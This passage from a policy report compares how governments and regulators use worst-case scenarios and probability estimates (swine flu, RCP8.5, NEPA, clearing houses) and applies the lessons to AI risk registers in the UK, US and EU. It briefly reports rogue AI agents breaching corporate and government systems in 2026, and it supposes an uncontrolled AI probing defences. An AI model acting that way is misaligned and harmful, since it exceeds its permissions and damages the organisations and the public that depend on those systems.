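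Experts' time is also limited. SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effect on one scenario. It also experimented with using language models to produce estimates at scale, with one expert checking for implausible values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls some results from using language models to simulate experts promising, but notes that the models can be unreliable at supplying starting probabilities. A simulated panel may also repeat published opinion, in which case its agreement with human experts is not independent evidence.

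*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, for risks with no historical record, and writing down the assumptions behind each choice. A band of 0.1–1% gives a fairer picture of what the assessor knows than a figure like 0.37%. A band is also often precise enough for a budget decision. If a programme is worth its cost only when the risk's probability is at least 2%, an official can reject it without knowing where in the 0.1–1% band the true figure lies.

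### Writing the probability down

A usable statement needs six things, as in this invented example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome threshold | AI-assisted cyberattacks cost the UK at least £100bn |
| Period | At least once in the five years from 2027 to 2031 |
| Range | Median 2%; middle half of forecasts 1–6%; average 4% |
| Conditions | Present safeguards continue, with no new programme |
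| Source | 30 forecasters, half of them security specialists, in two anonymous rounds |
| Confidence | Low, because no attack has come close to this size |

An official can use the average forecast of 4% to judge whether a programme is worth its cost. Spread evenly over the period, 4% is about 0.8% a year. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk of a £100bn loss would therefore be worth about £80m a year, so £200m a year would be too much to spend on it. The average matters because a few high forecasts can change the decision without moving the median. If five of the 30 forecasters had said 50% and the others had averaged 2%, the average would have been 10%, enough to justify the programme.

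The conditions attached to a forecast are the easiest part to forget. As a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, forecasters may predict few asteroid deaths because they assume somebody will deflect the asteroid, so a low forecast doesn't justify cancelling the deflection programme. Optimistic AI forecasters may likewise assume that governments will regulate. A ministry needs the probability with and without its programme to see how much the programme would reduce the risk.

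The range of a set of forecasts is also separate from how much confidence they deserve. If thirty forecasters copied the same weak source, their estimates would fall in a narrow range but deserve little confidence. Everybody can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

When officials express probabilities in words, they can choose between established scales. The British intelligence community's probability yardstick and the IPCC's main scale both have seven terms.

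| UK yardstick | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

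The British terms cover probability ranges with gaps between them, which discourages arguments about whether a risk is 36% or 38%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 1-in-200 chance counts as unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely, and IPCC authors are supposed to use the narrowest term that the evidence supports. Both systems keep confidence separate from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, while the IPCC uses five levels that reflect the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

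Neither scale suits extreme scenarios very well. The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 12% with mitigations. A British analyst would have to call that "highly unlikely", yet Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The panel's figures of 7% for an AI race and 9% for misalignment fall into a gap between British terms, and "remote chance" covers both a 4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk.

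The National Risk Register's bands work better for small probabilities. Their boundaries are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before, so they separate probabilities that the yardstick lumps together. But everything below 0.2% still falls into a single band, so a report on a very rare catastrophe should also give the probability as a number.

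## Worst cases in pandemic, climate, environmental and financial planning

Governments and regulators have planned around severe scenarios for decades, sometimes with stated probabilities and sometimes without. British health officials and climate scientists published severe scenarios without probabilities, and many readers took them for forecasts. American environmental regulators required a worst case and an indication of its probability, then dropped both requirements. Clearing houses use scenarios with no stated probability to decide how much money to hold, and the method works reasonably well.

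### Swine flu in 2009

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. Early reports from Mexico suggested that it killed a high proportion of the people it infected. The UK's pandemic plan, written in 2007, gave a range of 55,500 to 750,000 deaths. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the UK's four health ministers, describes how officials responded.

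On 16 July the UK government published a reasonable worst case for swine flu. In that scenario, up to 30% of the population, or 19 million people, would fall ill, and up to 0.35% of those would die, causing about 65,000 deaths. Around 30 people in the UK had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. Officials cut the worst-case figure twice as they learned more.

| Date | Share of population falling ill | Deaths |
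|---|---|---|
| July 2009, worst case | 30% | 65,000 |
| September 2009, worst case | 30% | 19,000 |
| October 2009, worst case | 12% | 1,000 more |
| March 2010, recorded | – | 457 |

The July figure of 65,000 was about 140 times the recorded toll. A worst case with a 1-in-20 chance of happening should look far too high after most outbreaks, so the gap alone doesn't prove the estimate was bad. But without a stated probability, nobody could tell afterwards whether the figure had been a sound 1-in-20 case or an exaggeration.

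Hine found unease about how officials had built the figure. They had set each quantity at its own reasonable worst case, which made the combination much less likely than any one of them. For example, if there was a 1 in 10 chance that at least 30% of people would fall ill, and an independent 1 in 10 chance that at least 0.35% of patients would die, the chance of both was 1 in 100. It may have been even lower, because doctors were missing many mild cases. Counting those cases would raise the estimated number of patients but lower the share who died.

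England's chief medical officer carefully explained to journalists that the figure of 65,000 deaths was for planning and was not a prediction. Some reported it responsibly, but many people still got the impression that the government was predicting that many deaths. In March 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee concluded that the figure had been useful to the NHS and other emergency responders but had led to sensationalised reporting. More broadly, the committee criticised the government for often seeking scientific advice only after an emergency had begun, and said the government's chief scientific adviser was too detached from the national risk assessment (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011).

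Even people who understood the term "reasonable worst case" struggled to explain it. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), the committee's chair called it "a prediction of the worst that might realistically happen". The chair contrasted this with a prediction of what will happen, but a listener could easily remember only the word "prediction".

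The public also heard about the worst case without a central forecast to compare it with. After the first wave, modellers had enough data to forecast the second very accurately, but Hine reports that the government never used those forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on its planning assumptions. Hine recommended publishing forecasts regularly, partly so that no single figure would get so much news coverage.

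### What the worst case paid for

The 65,000 figure did not determine the government's largest purchase, because ministers had already signed contracts on 26 June for 132 million doses of vaccine, enough to give everybody in the country two. They were following a strategy from the 2007 plan. Nobody yet knew how severe the new virus would be, and scientists thought each person would need two doses.

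One dose turned out to be enough for most people. The government could order anywhere between 30 million and 132 million doses before it signed, but it had much less freedom afterwards. One supplier had agreed to a break clause. The other had refused, and the government, which had ordered a total of 90 million doses from it, had to negotiate to cut deliveries to just under 35 million.

Williams (2010) reports that preparation and response cost £1.2bn, of which about £655m went on preparations for a pandemic, including vaccine deals, antiviral drugs and equipment. The government's appraisal valued each life saved at £1.6m. At that value, and counting only deaths, the £1.2bn would have had to save 750 lives to justify its cost. That is just over 1% of the deaths in the July worst case, but more than the number of people who died.

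This comparison is a little unfair to the programme. The vaccine and drugs may have prevented some deaths, fewer people fell ill, and part of the spending bought protection against later pandemics. Hine judged the response proportionate given what ministers knew, even though the pandemic was mild, but accepted that nobody could measure how many lives the response had saved. A stronger criticism is that the government found it hard to reduce its order as the news improved.

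Hine recommended that future contracts leave the quantity flexible. She also wanted ministers to make a deliberate choice early in a pandemic. They could prepare for the high end of the planning scenarios until evidence showed that the danger was smaller, or prepare for the likely outcome and risk overwhelming hospitals if the disease worsened quickly. She warned that without that choice, governments tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly.

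The worst case was more useful as a stress test, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely the scenario is. In May 2009 the Home Office checked local plans for handling bodies. Planning for 55,000 deaths was progressing, but plans had gaps at 210,000–315,000 deaths, and the gaps widened towards 750,000. By August every region it assessed had a plan for 65,000 deaths.

### One scenario for the next pandemic

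Hine asked officials to reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case" because people easily misunderstood it. Officials kept both the phrase and the old influenza scenario. A 2011 strategy, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published, again assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die. The figures took no account of hygiene, antiviral drugs or modern hospital care.

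In a population of 60 million, those rates give 750,000 deaths. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) calls it "relatively unlikely" that both rates would be so high together, but still recommends using 750,000 for national planning. Another document from the Inquiry tells local planners to aim to cope with 210,000–315,000 extra deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks, and to expect national help beyond that. The lower range works as a coverage standard because local services know how many deaths to prepare for and who takes over if there are more.

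Covid-19, which arrived in 2020, is caused by a coronavirus, not an influenza virus. The UK government's 2017 public risk register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but its scenario involved only several thousand patients and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, far more than in that scenario but fewer than in the influenza scenario.

The public inquiry's first report, UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), examined how well the country had prepared. According to the summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS trusts, it found five flaws in the assessment of risk:

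- planners relied too heavily on the single scenario of pandemic influenza;
- they concentrated on coping with a disease instead of preventing its spread;
- they did not consider how one failure could set off others;
- they overlooked long-term risks and their effects on vulnerable people;
- they did not connect the risk assessment closely enough to a plan.

The way officials wrote the worst case probably contributed to the second flaw. A scenario with no response measures is a sensible way to estimate how many hospital beds or mortuary places a country might need. But it takes the number of sick people as given, so it does not prompt planners to ask whether testing and quarantine could reduce that number. The 2007 plan had assumed that the UK could not stop a pandemic from spreading, and its policy was to keep borders open and allow mass gatherings.

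More attention to probability would not have fixed this by itself. Mark Sedwill, the country's most senior civil servant in early 2020, told the Covid Inquiry that the government was slow to act decisively at that time because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. A government with a prepared plan could have started the plan's cheap, reversible steps while scientists were still estimating the odds.

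The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The Inquiry also wants teams of outside experts to ask practical "what if" questions. For each catastrophic risk, the UK government has since drafted a document that sets out who would make decisions. However, its 2026 risk register still uses reasonable worst cases.

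A wider range of scenarios would have helped most if it had included a new respiratory disease that spread easily but that quarantine could slow. It is hard to say how many lives this would have saved, because ministers might still not have paid for the laboratories and contact tracers needed to prepare for it. A longer list also raises again the problem of how much weight to give each scenario, since a government cannot prepare equally for all of them.

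### How a high-emissions pathway became "business as usual"

Climate scientists argued about scenarios without probabilities long before AI researchers did. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and deliberately gave none of them a probability. In its next assessment, it used them to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed to know how likely the dangerous outcomes were, and that if the experts declined to estimate this, people who knew less would make their own guesses. For example, a reader who thinks every value in the IPCC's range of 1.4°C to 5.8°C is equally likely would give warming above 5°C an 18% chance, while one who thinks the middle is most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at each end, would give it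 7%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but the scenarios depended on population, technology and political choices that nobody could observe repeatedly. They feared that expert guesses would hide the uncertainty behind numbers that looked scientific. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about AI extinction estimates more than 20 years later.

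Their worry about false precision was reasonable, but Schneider was right about what users would do, as the scenario RCP8.5 shows. Climate modellers used it from about 2011. The number refers to the extra heating from human activity in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The scenario combined a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal, which put it near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy.

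Modellers had four main pathways to choose from, and RCP8.5 was the only one commonly presented as a world without climate policy. Many studies therefore called it "business as usual" and compared it with a low-emissions pathway. Most people take that phrase to mean the expected future, so the label made RCP8.5 seem highly probable, although nobody had estimated its probability.

Treating a worst-case scenario as the likely outcome can have a large effect on a budget. In a *Nature* article of January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that the policies of the time pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. If damage rises with the square of warming, a common assumption in simple economic models, it is 2.8 times as high at 5°C as at 3°C. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely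 outcome, but accepted that it could still be useful for exploring extreme risks.

Other scientists defended RCP8.5. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, found that the scenario's total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the real total. They also found that it best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under existing and announced policies, and called its emissions in 2100 "highly plausible". The press account *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) quotes their conclusion that if RCP8.5 did not exist, "we'd have to create it".

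Hausfather and Peters answered that the close match came from two errors that cancelled out. RCP8.5 had too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from changes in land use, such as clearing forests. They thought newer scenarios with moderate emissions fitted recent totals much better. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy maintained that RCP8.5 was still the pathway of its generation that best matched total emissions up to 2050.

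Warming depends on total emissions, so the defence has some force for a planner looking 20 or 30 years ahead. It is much weaker for 2100, because most of the coal in RCP8.5 is burned later in the century and a scenario can match the first 15 years for the wrong reasons. People who grade AI scenarios face the same difficulty.

CMIP7, the newest round of international climate modelling, keeps a high-emissions scenario but sets it below RCP8.5 and its direct successor. The scenario's designers now consider those older levels implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. A worst case can therefore become out of date as the world changes, partly because people acted on the warning. Extreme AI scenarios need a review date for the same reason.

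### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, part of the president's office, issued regulations for cases where an agency could not obtain an important fact because the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to find it out. If the agency wanted to proceed anyway, the regulations originally required it to analyse the worst case and give some "indication of the probability or improbability" that it would happen.

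The rule could make agencies consider accidents they would rather leave out. In 1983, for example, a federal appeals court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a tanker's entire cargo before approving an oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas.

The Federal Register (1986), the US government's official journal, records that the Council on Environmental Quality proposed in 1983 that agencies analyse only outcomes above a minimum probability. The Council withdrew the proposal after critics said it would weaken the study of rare but severe harms. It then asked for comments on the rule requiring worst-case analysis. Most of the 161 responses described problems with such analysis, although they accepted that agencies had to deal with missing information somehow.

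In April 1986 the Council replaced the requirement, which it said could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Under the new rule, an agency had to disclose that information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and assess the possible effects using generally accepted scientific methods. Agencies still had to consider rare catastrophes, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture".

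Some respondents wanted agencies to keep stating probabilities. The Council refused to require this but encouraged it where the data were fairly reliable. Others suspected that agencies disliked worst cases because they did not want to admit the possible harms of their own projects. The Council replied that the new rule did not let agencies avoid this, since they had to include responsible opposing views. That only partly answers the objection, because the agency promoting a project also made the first judgement about which evidence was credible.

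Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, describes the change as replacing worst-case analysis with a probability threshold, but the Council's own explanation suggests that the new test is about evidence. A one-in-a-million accident could pass if engineers understood how it would happen, while a harm that somebody thought 20% likely could fail for lack of evidence. Such a test limits speculation, but a budget official can't tell from it how likely the remaining scenarios are.

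The U.S. Supreme Court considered the Council on Environmental Quality's decision to replace its worst-case rule in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort on an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. An appeals court ruled that if the agency could not properly assess the environmental damage, it had to analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, finding that the National Environmental Policy Act had never required this. It accepted that the old rule had been more demanding in some respects, but thought the Council had good reason to stop agencies from "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

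The ruling settled what the law required but not whether worst-case analysis leads to better decisions. In 2025 the Council removed all of its regulations under the Act, so federal agencies no longer share the 1986 text as a common rule and now rely on the Act and their own procedures.

Cybercrime would probably pass a similar test for AI risks, because it has a long record and established methods of analysis. Loss of control over AI would be much less certain to pass, because researchers disagree about which methods are sound. If a government applied the test too strictly, it would ignore an unprecedented danger until an accident provided the evidence.

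### How clearing houses turn a scenario into a sum of money

A clearing house has to hold enough money to survive the default of one member in extreme but plausible market conditions, or of two members if it handles complex products or is important in several countries. When a member defaults, the clearing house first uses the collateral and other money that the member paid in. It then typically uses some of its own capital, and after that a fund that the other members have contributed to.

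Suppose a clearing house has three large members and tests three scenarios. The table shows each member's loss beyond its collateral, in millions of pounds.

| Scenario | Member A | Member B | Member C | Two largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of a past share crash | 400 | 250 | 100 | 650 |
| Repeat of a past interest-rate shock | 150 | 300 | 450 | 750 |
| Imagined energy crisis | 200 | 100 | 350 | 550 |

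A clearing house that must survive the default of any two members needs a £750m fund. Nobody has to estimate how often an interest-rate shock of that size happens, because regulators decided in advance which defaults the fund must cover. The finance ministry that received a report of a £105bn loss had no comparable rule about which losses it must be able to cover.

Market history limits arguments about what is plausible, because a clearing house can rarely leave the worst episodes on record out of its scenarios. It also knows what its members have bought and sold, so it can calculate fairly precisely how much a given price movement would cost. AI scenario writers usually have to guess both the event and the loss it would cause.

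International standards also expect clearing houses to run stress tests every day, review the scenarios at least monthly and validate their models at least once a year. If trading in energy contracts doubles, the next test will show the larger loss, and the clearing house can ask its members for more money. Regular reviews also mean it can correct a mistake in the original scenario without waiting years.

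Defaults occasionally provide a harder test of clearing houses' plans. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out Lehman's huge portfolio of interest-rate contracts without using other members' money. Nasdaq Clearing did worse in September 2018, when a Norwegian electricity trader defaulted after a sudden movement in power prices. His losses exceeded what he had paid in by €114m. Other members' contributions to the default fund covered €107m of that, as the fund was designed to do.

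The standard can also offer much less safety when there are more members. Suppose that in a crisis each member has a 1% chance of defaulting, independently of the others. With 20 members, three or more will default in about one crisis in 1,000. With 100 members, that rises to about one in 13. A fund built to survive any two defaults might run short in those cases. The danger is greater in practice because defaults tend to happen together.

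Members would also rather not tie up their money, so a clearing house has a commercial reason to prefer milder scenarios. Removing the interest-rate shock from the example would cut the required fund from £750m to £650m. Regulators can resist such changes because the scenarios are specific enough to inspect, and because they can insist on scenarios at least as severe as past episodes.

### Which of these conditions AI planning meets

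Governments could set coverage standards for AI at any time. They might require hospitals to keep treating patients for four days after an AI-assisted cyberattack, or banks to keep making payments if their largest AI supplier failed. Officials could estimate the cost of such a standard without agreeing on the chance of a catastrophe, and Parliament could debate whether the standard was too strict. No agreed standard exists for the largest dangers, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of control.

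AI planners can use years of records on fraud and cyberattacks to help set a minimum level of severity, although those records may understate what newer systems could do. They have no past losses to draw on for a catastrophe on the scale that the most severe AI reports describe, so they would have to choose a figure by judgement. The swine flu estimate shows how easily several cautious assumptions can produce a number that nobody knows how to interpret.

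Developers and governments can also test each new model, and a hospital can rehearse an outage every year. These tests show what a model can do and whether a plan works, but they don't record how often catastrophes happen or how much they cost. A government could therefore use a scenario to set a budget for hospital backups, much as a clearing house does. It could not yet do so for preventing a loss of control, because it has no agreed level of protection and no reliable way to calculate how much protection the money would provide.

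## How governments use extreme AI scenarios

Governments have begun to include AI in their risk assessments, emergency plans and rules for developers. Officials use AI scenarios mainly to describe dangers and to look for gaps in preparation. The main public documents from the UK and the United States contain no example of an AI scenario determining a budget. Some British assessments are classified or unpublished, so officials may have used scenarios to set budgets without announcing it.

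### AI in the British risk register

The UK government separates acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks are events with a clear beginning and end, such as floods and terrorist attacks, that need an emergency response. Chronic risks gradually damage the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government's guide to the 2026 National Risk Register puts AI among the chronic risks, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks.

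The register therefore covers AI mostly through its effects on other risks. Whenever a department updates its assessment of an acute risk, it has to show how chronic risks such as AI could interact with that risk or make it worse. For example, AI can automate cyberattacks and lower the skill they require. According to Defence Online (2026), the 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on water supplies, data infrastructure and police systems, and interference in the democratic process.

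This approach avoids counting the same disaster twice. If criminals use AI to shut down a water company, households need bottled water just as they would after any other cyberattack. But the register's likelihood bands can hide how much AI contributes, because most of them cover a fivefold range. If AI raised the chance of an attack on water supplies within two years from 1.2% to 4.8%, an attack would be four times as likely, but the risk would stay in the 1–5% band.

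Loss of control over AI is harder to fit under another heading. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include it. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not commit to including it, but said the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which covers loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood or budget for them in his answer, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide published that July still classed AI as a chronic risk.

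The label "acute risk" suits some effects of AI better than others. A slow fall in office workers' pay would develop over years, but an AI system that broke into hospital computers would cause an emergency within hours. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, rogue AI agents from four American companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. These breaches were far smaller than the catastrophes in AI risk reports, but they still needed a quick response.

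### The two-year horizon and the likelihood floor

Critics have suggested that the rules of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, on which the public register is based, exclude extreme AI scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues write that the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a given year.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report, describes UK officials using a two-year horizon to choose risks, but that horizon no longer applies to every risk. In June 2026 a minister told the Commons that the government's risk assessment covers two to five years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The two-year period now applies to malicious risks, which can change quickly, and the five-year period to accidents and natural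 hazards.

The Cabinet Office's method document includes a minimum likelihood for risks, but malicious risks can qualify without meeting it if there is evidence of intent and capability.

The floor alone would exclude very little. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, that chance is about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is above the floor. Less severe AI disasters are presumably more likely.

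The five-year horizon could exclude much more. Suppose an expert estimates a 10% chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe over the next 20 years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over the next five years is about 2.6%, enough for the register's middle band. If the expert expects the danger to begin only when much more capable systems arrive in six years, the five-year chance is zero, although the 20-year chance is still 10%.

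Officials update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they could add the risk as it came closer. This works if they can prepare within five years, but less well if they need a capability that takes longer to build, such as a new laboratory network or a trained group of specialists.

Officials also plan for risks they consider unlikely. The 2026 guide describes a national power cut as a low-likelihood, catastrophic risk, and it is one of six risks the guide discusses in detail. If officials decided that loss of control of AI was an acute risk, they could treat it the same way. They would still have to estimate its likelihood, and AI experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

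An AI system acting on its own is also hard to classify as malicious or non-malicious. If a developer accidentally loses control of a system, there is no human attacker with the intent that the exception for malicious risks requires. But the system might probe defences and change its tactics, and malicious risks have a shorter horizon because attackers do this.

Officials are reviewing the method. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report published with the new register, the review will consider using several scenarios for each risk, and lessons from the review will take effect from 2027. The Covid-19 Inquiry had asked for a wider range of scenarios. For AI, officials could then use one scenario about a cyberattack that lasts a few days and another about a system that nobody can switch off.

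### Testing the plans

In 2026 the British government carried out a National Capabilities Assessment, an internal check of whether it could cope with the consequences of its reasonable worst-case scenarios. It examined 23 response capabilities. For the first time, officials also set up a red team to look for flaws in the assessment, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office reports that it is now dealing with "systemic findings", but does not say what they were.

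Like any stress test, the assessment depends on which scenarios officials write. The Cabinet Office's account of it does not mention AI. If officials test only against the acute risks in the register, they will check whether the country can manage without power or water after an AI-assisted attack, but perhaps not whether anyone can find and shut down the AI system responsible.

Those shared consequences still matter. The government has assessed how well local emergency planners can deal with cyberattacks, telecoms failures, water shortages, excess deaths and several other problems. People who can deliver water after a burst main can also deliver it after an AI-assisted attack, even if they do not know how the attack began.

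The Cabinet Office also plans independent panels to examine preparations for emergencies that would affect the whole country at once, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Outside experts could be especially useful on AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is in companies and universities, but AI would still have to be chosen as a subject for one of the panels.

When the government published the 2026 register, the minister Darren Jones said, "we are well prepared". But in November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the government complacent and the country underprepared, as Raj (2026) reports in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*. The committee found that existing plans were largely out of date and dealt with emergencies one at a time.

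The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026) reports that a committee chaired by Baroness Coussins wanted ministers to speak openly about a possible cascade of emergencies, including malicious AI activity. Coussins described a cyberattack that causes a power cut, which stops transport and then empties food shops. Nine retailers sell about 95% of the UK's food.

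Separate plans can understate the risk of such a cascade. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a major cyberattack in the next two years and a 1% chance of a national power cut. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.05%. If one major cyberattack in ten causes a power cut, the chance of both is at least 0.5%, ten times as high. The attack might also disrupt payments and deliveries, making generators harder to refuel, so the combined loss could exceed the sum of the two separate losses.

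The committee proposed making regular stress tests a legal requirement for public and private organisations in sectors such as food, energy, water and medicines. Extreme AI scenarios would suit such tests. A supermarket, for example, could test whether it could run its warehouses for a week without its main software supplier. Parliament would have to decide how severe the tests should be, because preparing for a one-day outage and preparing for a three-month outage would require very different spending.

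### Where the money has gone

Most of the money announced with the 2026 register was for biological threats. Defence Online lists around £1bn of health protection measures to support a new pandemic strategy and £1.83bn for a network of biosecurity centres. It mentions no funding for an AI scenario, although some of the biosecurity money would also help against a disease designed with AI.

The register puts the five-year chance of its pandemic scenario at 5–25%, which helps officials judge spending on pandemics. Suppose the scenario would cost the country £300bn. The expected loss over five years is then between £15bn and £75bn. A £1bn programme would be worth its cost if it removed about 7% of the expected loss at the bottom of the range, or a little over 1% at the top. Officials cannot do the same calculation for loss of control with the public documents, which give no likelihood for it.

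The pandemic scenario may not have determined the £1bn in spending. Ministers had recently lived through Covid-19 and had to respond to an inquiry's recommendations, so they might have spent a similar amount if the register had used a different band.

In July 2026 the Bank of England estimated that a fall in AI share prices could cut UK GDP by 2.2%. The British economy produces about £3tn a year, so a cut of that size lasting one year would cost roughly £66bn. This scenario concerns financial markets rather than a loss of control over AI. The governor proposed no new measures at the time.

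A measure that cost £200m a year and cut the risk of a £66bn loss by a tenth would break even if the annual probability of that loss were about 3%. The Bank may have introduced no new measures because it thought the probability was lower than that, but it may instead have thought that banks already held enough capital to absorb the loss, or that no available measure would reduce the risk by a tenth.

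Governments can prepare without a large budget by holding exercises. The British government held a three-day pandemic exercise, its largest ever, and plans its biggest home defence exercise in decades for 2027. Ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse their response to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Such an exercise could easily include an AI-assisted cyberattack.

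### American assessments without likelihoods

In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as power, water and food supplies. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and the elections subsector. GAO, Congress's auditor, checked whether the agencies had completed six basic activities in each assessment and reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

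| Activity | Assessments that fully did it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify measures to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 |

Most of the assessments described threats, vulnerabilities and possible harm, but only one estimated how likely the threats were to succeed. None measured both the size of the harm and its probability, and GAO requires both to fully evaluate the level of risk.

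The official guidance asked agencies to consider attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of AI. Besides extreme scenarios, these categories include fairly ordinary problems, such as an AI tool that malfunctions at a utility. The difficulty of predicting superintelligence cannot explain why agencies left out probabilities for the ordinary problems too.

A more practical reason was that the agencies had only 90 days, and the Department of Homeland Security's first guidance did not fully cover the activities that GAO later checked. It was sensible to start by finding out where each sector used AI and which protections were available. Some protections, such as keeping a manual way to run a water plant, may be worth having even without a detailed estimate.

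Likelihood becomes more important when agencies have to choose between protections. Suppose one measure would prevent a $10bn loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year, and another would prevent a $1bn loss that has a 20% chance each year. The first saves $100m a year on average and the second saves $200m. An official who knew only the size of each loss would probably fund the first.

The department issued a new template in August 2024, but GAO found that it still did not fully deal with likelihood. Officials planned another update that November, in time for the next round of assessments in January 2025. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps quickly. On 20 January 2025, however, President Trump revoked the order that had required the annual assessments.

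Mengesha and colleagues cite the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan as an example of a country updating its AI incident response plans. Such plans can set out who should act after an attack, but they do not replace an estimate of how often attacks will happen.

A separate law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, required an assessment of threats on a much larger scale. RAND researchers published the assessment in 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Assessing these threats together helps officials notice dangers that no single department is responsible for. But probability estimates are less reliable for AI catastrophes than for volcanic eruptions, because eruptions have left a geological record and there is no comparable record for AI.

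### What the European code asks of developers

The European Union leaves much of the scenario writing to the companies that build AI. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models can sign its safety chapter, which commits them to writing "systemic risk scenarios" for each large-scale risk they identify. The risks they must always consider include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

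They also agree to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Under the code, assessments should therefore include a judgement about likelihood, which most of the American assessments lacked, but not necessarily a figure that a finance ministry could use. Even a wide numerical range would be more helpful than a word, because it can be enough to accept or reject a programme.

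Under the code, developers use scenarios to decide whether a model is safe enough to release and which safeguards to add, which is a different decision from the one a finance ministry faces. A government needs to consider the risk from all models together, including those from developers that have not signed the code. Even if each company finds the risk from its own model acceptable, the total risk to the public may be high. If ten models each carry an independent 1% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%.

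### Planning for a first disaster

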